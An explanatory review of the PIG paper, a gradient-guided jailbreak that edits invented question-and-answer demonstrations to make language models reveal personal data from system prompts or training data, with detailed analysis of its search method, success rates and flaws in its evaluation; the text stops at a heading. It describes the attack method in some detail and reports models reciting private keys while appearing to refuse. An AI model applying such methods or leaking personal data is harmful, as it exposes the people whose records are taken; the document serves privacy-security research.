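# PIG: a gradient-guided privacy jailbreak that extracts personal data from language models

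## What PIG attacks and why privacy needs its own test

PIG is a method for getting a language model to reveal personal data that its safety training should make it withhold. Wang, Cao and colleagues introduced it in *PIG* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025) to test how well language models protect privacy. PIG places invented questions and compliant answers before a real request. It then gradually rewords these examples, using measurements from inside the model, until the reply contains something that looks like the data the attacker wants.

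PIG targets personally identifiable information (PII), which is data that identifies a person, alone or in combination, such as a name, an address or a bank account number. An attack's secret is the particular piece of PII it tries to obtain. In tests where the secret was in the model's own instructions, Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate (the share of responses that contain the exact secret) averaging 98.9% on four openly downloadable models. The rate was 87.1% on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 58.6% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both 2024 models that newer ones have since replaced. How serious these results are depends on what the attacker had at the start, which the paper describes less clearly than it should.

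### Tokens, refusals and prompts

A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts a text. Given a run of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the run and repeating. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, set out the arithmetic. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

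$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make the training text more probable. Carlini and colleagues point out that the "optimal" solution to that task is to memorize the text. The formula also matters for privacy because it makes the next token depend on everything before it, whether that is an instruction, a customer record or a made-up example.

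After this training, a model will continue almost any text. Developers then train it further, on sample conversations and people's ratings of its answers, so that it behaves as an assistant and declines certain requests. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4 to reject questions about private information. But a refusal is only a likely continuation. Nothing blocks access to the data, and different text before the same question can make another continuation more likely. A jailbreak is an input that exploits this to get a safety-trained model to do what it was trained to refuse.

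PIG uses in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights. It places demonstrations before the real request, each consisting of an invented question and a compliant answer. After five demonstrations in which someone asks for a stranger's account number and receives it, the model is more likely to answer a sixth such question. Wang and colleagues call the whole block of demonstrations the privacy context. They tune its tokens with a method that builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a token-swapping search from 2023.

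In a working product, the operator (the company that runs the service) puts a system prompt before the user's message, with instructions and often data. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the system prompt and the user's message. Wang and colleagues test with two kinds of system prompt, a plain one and a defensive one that adds an instruction to protect privacy.

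An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how changing each input token would shift the probability of a given answer. With black-box access, an attacker can only send text and read the reply. Anyone can download the weights of the Llama, Mistral and Vicuna models in the PIG tests, but people outside the companies that made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 have only black-box access to those models.

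### Two places a secret can leak from

Suppose a phone company runs a customer-service bot, and its engineers have pasted the records of four customers (Ines, Farid, Joan and Tomasz) into the system prompt so that the bot can check callers' details. Someone who isn't one of these customers asks the bot for Farid's bank account number. If the bot gives it, the model has leaked the number from its context by copying text from a few hundred tokens back. This can happen even if the number was never on the internet.

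Now suppose Joan once posted her phone number on a hobby forum, a crawler collected the page, and the model's developer trained on it. If the bot produces her number when no record in the context contains it, the leak came from the training data. The phone company can remove Farid's record from the prompt right away, but it can't remove Joan's number, which would be stored in the model's weights.

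That condition is far from certain. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) summarizes controlled studies in which memorization depended on how often an example occurred relative to the size of the corpus, and on when in training it appeared. Near-copies of a text can also lead a model to memorize it. Even verbatim memorization does not reliably predict whether a model will reveal the information in response to a plain question. These findings do not apply to Farid's case. *PANOPTICON* (2026) likewise separates leakage at the time of use from memorization, because such leakage does not rely on memorization and measuring it requires its own dataset.

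Recent work has also weakened the evidence for training-data leakage of PII. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three multilingual models with a public training corpus, prompting them in 32 languages with the 100 tokens that had preceded each email address or phone number. The largest model reproduced about 1.1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. When it reproduced an email address, about 90% of the address on average overlapped with the prompt, compared with 50% when it failed. Among cases with little overlap, the success rate was nearly zero. Most of the apparent memorization was pattern completion, such as adding the company's domain to a surname. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, and Carlini and colleagues had found that larger models memorize more, so the result may not hold for the largest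 ones. It is still a good reason to check whether the prompt behind any reported leak already contained much of the answer.

The PIG paper tests both routes. It uses invented records in system prompts to test extraction from the context, and Enron's published emails to test extraction from the training data. The headline figures come from the system prompt tests.

Context leakage also differs from harmful text such as weapon instructions, because whether a bot should disclose an account number depends on who is asking. Ines should be able to get hers, but a stranger should not. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by training a model never to write account numbers. *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025) builds its tests around this distinction, labelling each item in a person's profile as appropriate or inappropriate to disclose in the task at hand.

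### Why earlier tests fell short

The first large demonstration of training-data extraction predates safety-trained chatbots. Carlini and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that had not been trained to refuse requests, and picked out 1,800 passages that the model gave suspiciously high probability. More than 600 were verbatim training text, and one extraction included a person's full name, address, email, phone and fax numbers.

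*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of memorization that earlier work had measured under one name. Discoverable memorization is what a model reproduces when the tester supplies the text that came just before it in the training data, which requires having that data already. Extractable memorization is what an attacker without the data can get. Under existing extraction methods, ChatGPT appeared some 50 times more private than any earlier model. The researchers then found a prompt that broke it out of its chat style, and it emitted training text at 150 times the previous rate, producing more than ten thousand examples for about $200 in fees. The attack worked only on ChatGPT, but it showed that a model can resist existing attacks and still hold the data, so a test that stops at the first refusal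 can't establish that the data is safe from extraction.

In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to extract PII with a jailbreak. They gave ChatGPT the names of people in the Enron emails and asked for their email addresses. For 88 addresses at Enron's domain, direct requests produced no addresses on the first try. A multi-turn jailbreak that also invited the model to guess produced 85 addresses, 37 of them correct. For 100 addresses at other domains, the same jailbreak produced 97 answers, none of them correct.

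The last result is the best short argument for testing privacy separately. The model answered 97 of 100 requests, which jailbreak research would usually count as a bad failure, yet it leaked nobody's address. Even the 37 correct answers are weaker evidence of leakage than they seem, because Li and colleagues note that Enron addresses mostly follow a first-name, last-name pattern, so a correct one may be a good guess. Luo and colleagues later measured this confound.

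Wang and colleagues argue that models now refuse most plain requests, while general jailbreaks aim for a compliant answer and often fail to extract the secret. Their figures support the first claim for the commercial models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each refused 91.4% of plain requests under the plain system prompt and all of them under the defensive one. The claim holds less well for small open models. Meta's LLaMA3-8b refused only 15% under the plain prompt and revealed the secret in 89.6% of responses, though the defensive prompt cut that rate to under 1%.

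Some general jailbreaks fail as Wang and colleagues describe, avoiding refusals but usually not extracting the private data. Cipher, which re-encodes the request, met no refusals from LLaMA2-7b but obtained the secret only 0.36% of the time. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a layered story, met no refusals from GPT-4o under the plain prompt but succeeded in only 14.3% of cases. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to the complexity of the scenarios. A model can also leak data while refusing. In one of their examples, LLaMA2 recites a private key and then apologizes at length for being unable to share it.

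However, general jailbreaks can also extract secrets, so the argument goes too far if it rules this out. Jailbroken, a collection of 29 general techniques, got every secret out of GPT-4o under the plain system prompt, slightly more than PIG did. This is plausible because when the record is in the context, an agreeable answer will often be the correct one. Under the defensive prompt, PIG did better on GPT-4o, reaching 77.1% to Jailbroken's 37.1%.

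### What the attacker already has

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can do and knows. Wang and colleagues assume one with full access to an open model, able to compute gradients and the loss, and they add that the resulting prompts also work on closed models. The loss is the negative log probability that the model gives to a chosen opening of its answer, and the search tries to lower it:

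$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P_\theta(R' \mid [C;Q])$$

Here *C* is the privacy context and *Q* is the real request. *R′* is the chosen opening, a compliant phrase that names the person and the type of data but stops just before the value, because the attacker does not know it.

Wang and colleagues don't say whether the system prompt, which contains the secret, was present when they computed gradients. It doesn't appear in the formula or in the optimization step of their diagram of the method, but the notation is too loose to show that the search ran without the private records. In the same algorithm, they write the reply that is checked for PII as a response to *C* and *Q* alone. They evidently omit the system prompt there as shorthand, since without it the context tests would have no secret to find, and they may have omitted it from the loss for the same reason. The paper links to a code repository,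 which is the place to check before relying on the white-box figures.

If the system prompt was present, the attacker in the phone company's case would be running a private copy of the model with all four customers' records loaded into it, and could read Farid's number by opening the file. The 98.9% would then be the result of a stress test. It would show that a determined search can find inputs for which these models' safety training fails, which is useful to whoever trains them, but an attacker who already had the records would not need to extract them from the model.

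If the system prompt was absent, the attack is more worrying, because an attacker who learned which open model the company uses could download it, tune the demonstrations without any records, and send the finished text to the live bot. But PIG checks a fresh reply after every round of the search, for up to 500 rounds, and stops when one contains possible PII. To do this against records they can't see, attackers would have to query the live service each round, and an operator might notice. They could instead tune against a mock system prompt with invented customers, then try the result on the real one. Wang and colleagues report no experiment of this kind, which would best show how much an outsider could steal.

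The same question applies to the results on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, because the authors attacked those models with prompts that had already succeeded on the open ones, without computing new gradients. If those earlier runs had access to the records, the search had help that an outsider would lack. That help may have been small, since the demonstrations concern other people and the loss never includes the secret's value, but no result in the paper measures it.

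Das and colleagues assume an attacker much more like the stranger writing to the phone company. This attacker has black-box access and knows the public description of the task, but does not see the private profile. It converses with the model over many turns, and it obtained protected details in up to 75% of conversations. They also point out that no real attacker can be sure of having succeeded without knowing the true value. A stranger who receives ten digits for Farid can't tell whether they are his account number or were made up in the style of the demonstrations, while the researchers can check them against the record they wrote.

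The ambiguity mostly disappears for training data. Someone who downloads a model has its weights but can't read Joan's phone number directly from them, so a real attacker could have reason to run a white-box search for memorized PII.

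## How PIG searches for a prompt and how it differs from GCG

PIG first identifies the kind of personal data requested, then builds demonstrations that disclose the same kind of data about invented people, and finally changes tokens in those demonstrations until the model answers the real request. Only this last stage uses gradients. It is mostly the same as GCG, but it starts from different text and can change different tokens.

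### Building the demonstrations

In the first stage, Wang and colleagues give GPT-4 the request and a list of nine PII types, including names, home addresses and bank account numbers, and ask it to identify the types and specific items in the request. If the request is for Farid's bank account number, GPT-4 should return his name and the type "bank account number".

In the second stage, PIG uses the request as a template. It replaces Farid's name with an invented one, adds an answer containing an invented account number, and repeats this for several more names. In the main experiments, the privacy context contains five of these demonstrations.

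Such demonstrations are easy to make because any random string of digits will pass for an account number. Earlier attacks that used demonstrations to obtain harmful text needed a model without safety training to write the harmful answers.

### Why the search aims for an opening

Because the attacker doesn't know the secret, the third stage minimizes the loss of the reference opening *R′*, the compliant phrase that stops just short of it. Written out token by token, that loss is:

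$$\mathcal{L}(C)=-\log P_\theta(R'\mid [C;Q])=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P_\theta(r'_i\mid C,Q,r'_1,\dots,r'_{i-1})$$

As before, *C* is the privacy context, *Q* is the real request, and [*C*;*Q*] is the two joined end to end. The opening is the *m* tokens *r′*₁ to *r′*ₘ, and *θ* is the model's weights, which stay fixed. A loss of 0 would mean that the model is certain to begin its reply with this opening. The logarithm is natural, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of about 13.5%.

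The idea of targeting an opening phrase comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG. Harmful requests can usually be answered in many ways, so Zou, Wang and colleagues didn't prescribe a particular answer. They found that a model that begins with an affirmative phrase tends to carry on and answer. They also made the phrase repeat the request, because a search for a single agreeable word can succeed with a prompt that produces an affirmative response to something else. PIG's opening names the person and the data type, which should have the same effect.

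A request for a secret has only one right answer, so the argument needs an extra step. Zhu and Tran (2025), in *GEP*, supply it for another GCG-based attack on PII. They planted 1,000 pairs of names and symptoms in the training data of a small medical chatbot and tried to recover the symptoms. If *s* is the known phrase that comes before a secret *d*, and *T* is the text under the attacker's control, then

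$$P(s,d\mid T)=P(s\mid T)\times P(d\mid T,s)$$

An attacker can raise the first factor without knowing *d*, and Zhu and Tran assume the second will rise too. Their attack did recover 40 to 60 times as many symptoms as a fixed query template, though the template recovered very few. With one method of generating text, the template recovered none and the attack recovered 3.27%.

The assumption is much safer when the secret is in the system prompt, because a model that has just written the words leading up to Farid's account number can copy the digits from his record. When the secret is in the training data, the second factor may stay near zero however likely the model is to start the sentence. The model can also refuse after writing the opening. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows GCG getting a model to produce the target phrase, after which the model writes that it can't assist.

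### The loop PIG shares with GCG

Changing text means replacing one token with another, so it can't be adjusted by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. With 100 editable tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 3.2 million possible single-token swaps, and finding the exact loss for each would require running the model on it. GCG uses gradients to avoid most of these runs.

Inside the model, every token corresponds to a list of numbers called its embedding. Xu and colleagues explain the shortlist with the standard linear approximation:

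$$\mathcal{L}(e_v)\approx\mathcal{L}(e_i)+\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}^{\top}(e_v-e_i)$$

Here *eᵢ* is the embedding of the current token at position *i*, and *eᵥ* is the embedding of a possible replacement. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the last term estimates how much the swap would raise or lower the loss. One gradient computation provides these estimates for all 3.2 million swaps. The estimates are rough because a swap makes a large change to the embedding, and the approximation is reliable only for small changes. Xu and colleagues add that the ranking can place a token that is far away in a mediocre direction above a closer one in a better direction.

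GCG therefore uses the estimates only to shortlist the *k* replacements with the best estimates for each editable token. It then makes *B* copies of the prompt and, in each copy, replaces one randomly chosen editable token with a random token from its shortlist. In one copy the invented name "Bruno" might become "Brunch", and in another a 7 in his invented account number might become a semicolon. GCG runs the model on every copy to compute the exact losses, then starts the next iteration from the copy with the lowest loss. The published algorithm doesn't compare this copy with the prompt it replaces, so the loss can go up from one iteration to the next.

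PIG uses the same loop as GCG, with the settings Zou and colleagues used, *k* = 256 and *B* = 512. It adds only a check of the model's reply after each iteration.

If the privacy context has 100 editable tokens, the shortlists hold 100 × 256 = 25,600 swaps, and the search scores 512 of them (2%) in each iteration. If only the 20 tokens in names and account numbers are editable, there are 5,120 swaps, and the search scores 10% of them in each iteration. Over 500 iterations, the search can score 256,000 candidates for a single request. Running it separately under each of PIG's three rules for choosing tokens raises the maximum to 768,000.

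GCG edits a 20-token suffix that follows the request and starts out meaningless, while PIG edits the demonstrations that come before the request, which already make sense.

### Three rules for choosing tokens

The random rule makes every token in the privacy context editable, which gives the search the most freedom. Earlier evidence suggests that this helps. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, a nearly identical 2020 method that chooses one position in advance at each step and tests replacements only there. With the same number of candidates per step, GCG got Llama 2 to produce 57% of a set of exact harmful strings, and AutoPrompt got 3%. But the random rule spreads its samples across all the tokens, so many may go to words that hardly matter.

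Under the entity rule, the search edits only the tokens of the invented PII. Wang and colleagues reason that these tokens are central to the demonstrations and that leaving the rest alone largely preserves their format and meaning. With fewer tokens to edit, the samples cover more of the available swaps, but the search can't change the questions' wording or the agreeable phrases in the answers, even if that would help more.

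The dynamic rule averages the gradient at each token, ranks the tokens by that average, and makes the top *M* editable. With *M* = 64, each iteration samples about 3% of the shortlisted swaps. In principle, this focuses the search on the tokens that most affect the loss. However, someone has to choose *M*, and the gradient may be only a rough guide to positions, as it is to replacements. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) provides some support for the idea. Its method, MAGIC, also uses gradients to choose positions. It succeeded in 74% of cases, compared with 54% for GCG, and ran 1.5 times as fast.

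### What the demonstrations and the search each add

Demonstrations alone are enough against weakly protected models. Wang and colleagues tested 0 to 50 demonstrations on 70 sampled requests. Success was high on such models but not on LLaMA2, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5, where adding more demonstrations made little difference. In a separate test with five fixed demonstrations and the defensive system prompt, LLaMA2 never revealed the secret and LLaMA3 revealed it 27.5% of the time.

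The demonstrations do give the search a much better start. GCG's initial loss was about four times PIG's. The loss is logarithmic, so the difference in probability depends on the actual values. With losses of 8 for GCG and 2 for PIG, the reference opening would be e⁶, or about 400, times as likely under PIG. With losses of 4 and 1, it would be about 20 times as likely. The second pair fits the plots by Wang and colleagues, whose loss scales go up to 4.5 for GCG and 1 for PIG. PIG starts ahead because the demonstrations contain several answers that begin almost exactly like the reference opening, and language models are good at continuing a pattern.

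*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) lists several works that found GCG's speed and success highly sensitive to its initial tokens. I-GCG, introduced in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024), exploits this by finding a suffix for an easy question and using it as the starting point for harder ones. PIG's contribution is to get a good starting point from the request itself, without an earlier successful attack.

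Wang and colleagues also found that PIG's success rose faster than GCG's even when their losses were close. This may be because the loss covers only the opening of the response, while the demonstrations also show a value following it with no refusal or warning in between. That would raise the second factor in Zhu and Tran's equation, which the search never measures. Wang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

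The most informative comparison limits every search to 100 iterations. These are the attack success rates under the defensive prompt:

| Search | LLaMA2-7b | LLaMA3-8b |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCG | 2.86% | 28.6% |
| PIG, random rule | 68.6% | 65.7% |
| PIG, entity rule | 31.4% | 62.9% |
| PIG, dynamic rule | 82.9% | 48.6% |
| PIG, all three combined | 85.7% | 88.6% |

Every version of PIG beat GCG by a wide margin on both models. On LLaMA2, fixed demonstrations had extracted nothing and GCG almost nothing, so the gain came from combining demonstrations with search. With the plain prompt, the gap on LLaMA2 was also large (14.3% for GCG and 80% to 100% for PIG's three rules), but GCG already reached 97.1% on LLaMA3.

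No rule was clearly best. The dynamic rule did best on LLaMA2 and worst on LLaMA3. The scores differ in steps of 1/35, which suggests about 35 requests per system prompt. The random rule's lead over the entity rule on LLaMA3 is therefore probably a single request.

Wang and colleagues also ran the random rule on AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues built to test GCG. The test used 50 requests, up to 500 iterations, and demonstrations written by a Mistral model without safety training.

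| Model | GCG success | GCG time | PIG success | PIG time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA2-7b | 58% | 34 h 59 min | 100% | 24 h 06 min |
| Mistral-7b | 100% | 8 h 11 min | 100% | 1 h 18 min |
| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 1 h 50 min | 98% | 54 min |
| LLaMA3-8b | 80% | 37 h 44 min | 96% | 20 h 42 min |

PIG was faster on every model, by a factor of about 1.5 to 6. So the approach isn't specific to privacy, and editing demonstrations seems to be a better way to use GCG's loop in general.

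### How fair the comparison is

The combined score counts a request as a success if any of three searches extracts the secret, while GCG got only one search. Any attack with some randomness will do better with three tries, and Wang and colleagues don't report results for GCG, or for PIG's random rule, run three times from different starts. They attribute the gain partly to the rules complementing each other, but the gain can be explained without that. If the three searches had failed independently, pooling them would have produced about 96% on LLaMA2 and 93% on LLaMA3, which is more than the combined scores in the table. Pooling is also less useful to a real attacker, who might get three different account numbers and not know which was correct.

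Still, the extra tries can't account for most of PIG's lead. GCG had 500 iterations in the main tests, while the three PIG searches had 300 in total in the short comparison. Under the defensive prompt, GCG reached 8.57% on LLaMA2 and 68.6% on LLaMA3, both below PIG's combined scores. Each PIG candidate takes more computation because the prompts are longer, but the gap on LLaMA2 is too big for that to matter much.

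Position could also explain PIG's gain, since PIG edits text before the request and GCG edits text after it. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested GCG with its tokens before or after the request, using 100 AdvBench requests and five models. Neither position was consistently better. Tokens before the request succeeded more often on Qwen (60%, against 45% after it), but less often on all three models that also appear in the PIG tests: 35% against 40% on Llama 2, 71% against 94% on Mistral, and 83% against 91% on Vicuna. Moving the tokens to the front is therefore unlikely to explain PIG's gain, and may even have reduced it.

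In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inserted five tokens at every possible point in each of 50 harmful requests and ran 100 steps of GCG on Llama 2 for each point. The end of the request was never the best place to insert them. Spreading tokens over several points could also lower the loss faster than keeping them together. PIG's edits are spread over a long stretch of text, though not within the real request, so PIG may benefit from the same effect, but nobody has measured how much.

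The comparison also depends on how good the GCG baseline is. Wang and colleagues ran GCG with a public toolkit's default settings. Their 58% on AdvBench with LLaMA2 is close to the 56% that Zou and colleagues reported and the 54% that Xu and colleagues got, so they don't appear to have run it badly. But default settings leave a lot of room for improvement. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 attack methods, with equal compute, on making a model output ten random tokens, a task with no privacy or safety content. Averaged over five models, GCG's final loss was 4.43 untuned and 3.26 after 100 trials of automatic tuning, close to the 3.23 of the best untuned method. *Claudini* warns that comparisons with untuned baselines can overstate what a new method contributes. The benchmark also weakens the case for the dynamic rule, because MAGIC's average loss was 5.18, worse than untuned GCG's.

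PIG's search used GCG's standard values of *k* and *B*, so tuning them might help both methods, but a random-token task can't show by how much. More seriously, Wang and colleagues compare PIG with the original GCG but with none of its improved versions. Xu and colleagues report scores of 100% on AdvBench with Llama 2 for both I-GCG and their own method, the same as PIG's. It isn't known whether those methods would do as well at extracting account numbers from a system prompt.

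The most useful test missing from the paper would leave the five demonstrations unedited, put the request after them, and use GCG to optimize a suffix. This would separate the effect of having demonstrations from the effect of editing them. The closest result in the paper comes from the Enron emails, where both methods were tested with five example addresses in the prompt. PIG extracted more correct addresses than GCG on all four open models, but it led by only two percentage points on Vicuna.

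## What the benchmarks and success rates show

PIG's results for secrets in the system prompt are good evidence of leakage, because the testers can check every answer against records they supplied. Its results for the Enron email addresses, which the models may not have memorized, are much weaker evidence than they appear to be.

### The two tests and their metrics

To test leakage from the context, Wang and colleagues used 560 privacy queries from TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark. The queries cover seven types of PII: home addresses, social security numbers, phone numbers, phone passwords, SSH private keys (which give access to a server), driver's license numbers and bank account numbers. In the printed examples, the system prompt tells the model it is a database manager, lists one type of data for four people, and adds that the question comes from a third party who isn't in the database. The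 request then gives a pretext, such as server maintenance or an award nomination. The plain version identifies the requester as an outsider but doesn't tell the model to protect the data.

The test for leakage from training data uses public emails between employees of the energy company Enron, which researchers generally assume developers have trained on. Each prompt gives a person's name and asks for their email address. There are 400 prompts, from four templates with 50 samples each, used once with no example addresses (zero-shot) and once with five (five-shot). The approach follows *DecodingTrust* (2023), which used about 3,300 pairs of names and addresses and left out addresses at Enron's own domain because anyone can predict them from the name.

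The attack success rate (ASR) counts a response only if it contains the whole correct value:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\,p_i \text{ is a substring of } r_i\,]$$

Here *pᵢ* is the secret, *rᵢ* is the response, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The refusal rate (RtA, for "refuse to answer") is the share of responses that a small classifier labels as refusals. Approximate match, which applies only to the Enron test, is the share of responses that contain an email suffix such as ".com" or ".edu".

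The models always chose the most probable next token, which makes the results repeatable. Live services usually add some randomness, so the same prompt might leak personal data on one attempt and not on the next, a variation the scores don't measure.

### Secrets in the system prompt

Averaging the published success rates over the plain and defensive system prompts gives these figures:

| Method | Four open models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 |
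|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 26.2% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Five fixed demonstrations | 50.2% | 2.9% | 10.0% |
| CodeChameleon | 31.5% | 78.6% | 47.1% |
| GCG | 75.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Jailbroken | 86.9% | 68.6% | 20.0% |
| PIG | 98.9% | 87.1% | 58.6% |

PIG has the highest average in every column. On the open models, its lead comes from the two Llama models, especially LLaMA2 with the defensive prompt, where PIG succeeded in 91.4% of cases and the next best method, Jailbroken, in 28.2%. On the other two open models, Mistral and Vicuna, GCG and Jailbroken also scored at least 97% under both prompts.

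PIG's closest competitor on the closed models is CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request and includes a function for decoding it. CodeChameleon needs no gradients, and it did far better on GPT-4o than on the small open models. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger models' stronger reasoning. Newer models have replaced both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so both methods' scores are weak evidence about current products.

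Wang and colleagues don't state how many queries they put to the closed models, but they probably used a sample of 35 from the 280 queries for each system prompt, with five for each type of PII. The scores suggest these numbers, since every score for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 is a multiple of 1/35, or about 2.86%, while scores for plain requests to the open models are multiples of 1/280. The 100-iteration comparison used a sample of 70 queries, which would also be 35 per prompt.

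If that is right, PIG's 85.7% on Claude 3.5 under the plain prompt is 30 of 35, and CodeChameleon's 82.9% is 29 of 35. The 95% confidence interval for 30 of 35 runs from roughly 71% to 94%, so a difference of one query is too small to show which method is better. With both prompts pooled, PIG leads by only 41 to 33 out of 70 on Claude 3.5 and 61 to 55 on GPT-4o. If the samples are treated as independent, those leads are 11 points, give or take 16, and 9 points, give or take 12. Both methods probably faced the same queries, so a query-by-query comparison might be more decisive, but the paper reports only totals.

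The larger gaps are visible even in small samples. Five fixed demonstrations extracted 2 of 70 secrets from GPT-4o, while PIG's edited ones extracted 61. Some of the edits' effect clearly transferred from the open models they were optimized on to GPT-4o. The size of that effect is less clear because Wang and colleagues don't say how many transferred prompts they tried per query. If they tried several different prompts and counted any success, the rate for a single prompt would be lower.

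### Refusals that contain the secret

On LLaMA2 with the plain prompt, the classifier labeled 77.1% of the responses to PIG as refusals, but the success rate was 100%, so all of those refusals contained the secret. With the defensive prompt, the classifier labeled 94.3% of responses as refusals, and 91.4% of responses contained the secret. At least 85.7% of responses were therefore labeled as refusals and still contained the secret.

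GPTFuzzer, which automatically generates variations on jailbreak templates, shows the same pattern as PIG. GPT-4o's refusal rate against GPTFuzzer was 100% under the plain prompt, but the attack still got the secret in 82.9% of cases.

The classifier's refusal label may be correct for these responses, since a reply that contains a private key followed by an apology for being unable to share it does read like a refusal. But the refusal rate doesn't measure protection. If the phone company from the earlier example logged only whether its bot had refused, its records could show near-perfect behavior while the bot was giving out account numbers. Searching each reply for the customers' actual data would catch these cases.

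### Email addresses from training data

In the zero-shot Enron test, PIG cut refusals to zero and raised approximate match to 100% on all four open models. But its success rate was 0%, with no correct address in 800 responses. The only method to score above zero was Jailbroken, whose 0.5% success rate on Vicuna would be one address in 200.

With five example addresses in the prompt, the success rates rise sharply:

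| Method | LLaMA2-7b | Mistral-7b | Vicuna-7b | LLaMA3-8b | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 12.5% | 9.5% | 47.0% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| GCG | 10.0% | 25.0% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 28.8% |
| Jailbroken | 49.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 38.5% | 51.0% |
| PIG | 62.5% | 47.0% | 57.0% | 41.0% | 51.9% |

PIG succeeds about twice as often as plain requests, but barely more often than the older Jailbroken method, which beats it on Mistral and Vicuna. GCG's scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests it was tested on only 20 prompts per model. With 20 prompts, GCG's 55% on Vicuna would have a confidence interval of about 34% to 74%, which is too wide to rank it against the other three methods in the table on that model.

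Approximate match adds very little information, because a response passes if it contains ".com" anywhere, even in an address that belongs to someone else or that the model made up. One of the failures that Wang and colleagues print counts as an approximate match by the paper's definition, although Mistral only lists the five people from the prompt with their addresses and states that it has no address for the target.

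PIG stops searching at the first possible PII, which makes the figure even less informative. Wang and colleagues report that approximate match came close to 100% within a few attempts, so on this test the search presumably stopped at the first plausible address, whether or not it was correct.

*Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses more helpful measures for Enron email addresses, scoring the whole address, the part before the @ sign and the domain separately. Scoring PIG's results this way would distinguish a model that revealed someone's employer but not their username from one that revealed neither.

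### Guessing an address from a name

The five examples contain other people's addresses, so they can't directly reveal the target's. They might prompt the model to reproduce something it had memorized. They also show what a typical address looks like, which makes guessing easier.

Some versions of the test are easier still. In *BEAVER* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying model behavior, all five examples come from the target's own email domain, so the model only has to work out the username. Wang and colleagues print two five-shot prompts, both of which mix several domains, but they don't say whether all 200 do.

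Luo and colleagues measure how much of an answer the prompt already supplies. They convert the prompt *p* and the target *s* to lower case, strip out everything except letters and digits, and find the longest run of characters that appears in both:

$$c(s,p)=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\nu(s),\nu(p))}{|\nu(s)|}$$

Here *ν* is the cleaning step, LCS is the length of the longest shared run, and the vertical bars give the length of the cleaned target. A score of 0 means the prompt and the target share no characters, and a score of 1 means the prompt contains all of the target. The score for an email address is the average of separate scores for the username and the domain without its ending (".com" and the like), weighted by length.

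Suppose Joan's surname is Fenwick, her address is joan.fenwick@bluepost.example, and the prompt is "The email address of Joan Fenwick is". The prompt contains all 11 letters of her username, but its longest match with the 8-letter domain name "bluepost" is a single letter, so the overlap is (11 + 1)/19, or about 0.63. If the prompt also includes a colleague's address at bluepost.example, the overlap rises to 1, and a model that had never seen Joan's address could easily produce it. If her address were quartz58@bluepost.example, the overlap with the original prompt would be 2/16, or about 0.13, and a correct answer would be much better evidence of memorization.

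When Luo and colleagues gave their largest model only a name, it recovered no addresses with an overlap below 0.36, the average for that test, in any of the 32 languages. They also collected 16,826 new samples and removed every address that appeared in the training set. At the same level of overlap, the models recovered these unseen addresses about as often as those in the training set. A correct answer at high overlap is therefore hardly evidence of memorization.

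Another test used the Enron emails and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training data includes those emails. Given prompts that identified people only by name, the model produced 28 correct email addresses across four templates, a rate of 0.21%. Half were at general email providers, and the usernames nearly always matched the person's name.

None of these models was in the PIG tests, and Luo and colleagues did not try white-box attacks. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason not to dismiss memorization entirely. The researchers prompted GPT-J with the exact text that preceded each Enron address in its training data. With 50 tokens of that text, 12.5% of the addresses it produced were correct. With 200 tokens, the share rose to 18.2%, or 537 addresses. Prompts with only a name never yielded more than 68 correct addresses.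 Some of the difference must come from cues, since the preceding text often mentions names and employers. In this kind of test, Luo and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.77 for GPT-J's correct answers and 0.55 for its wrong ones. But that gap is smaller than for their multilingual models, so some of the correct answers may be real recall.

PIG's 51.9% could therefore reflect mostly guessing, mostly recall or a mixture. Recall from a name alone looks unlikely because the zero-shot score is 0%, but the examples could still help a model retrieve what it has memorized. Wang and colleagues could test this by reporting success only for addresses with low overlap, or by running the same attack on comparable addresses that the models can't have seen.

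### When exact matching is enough

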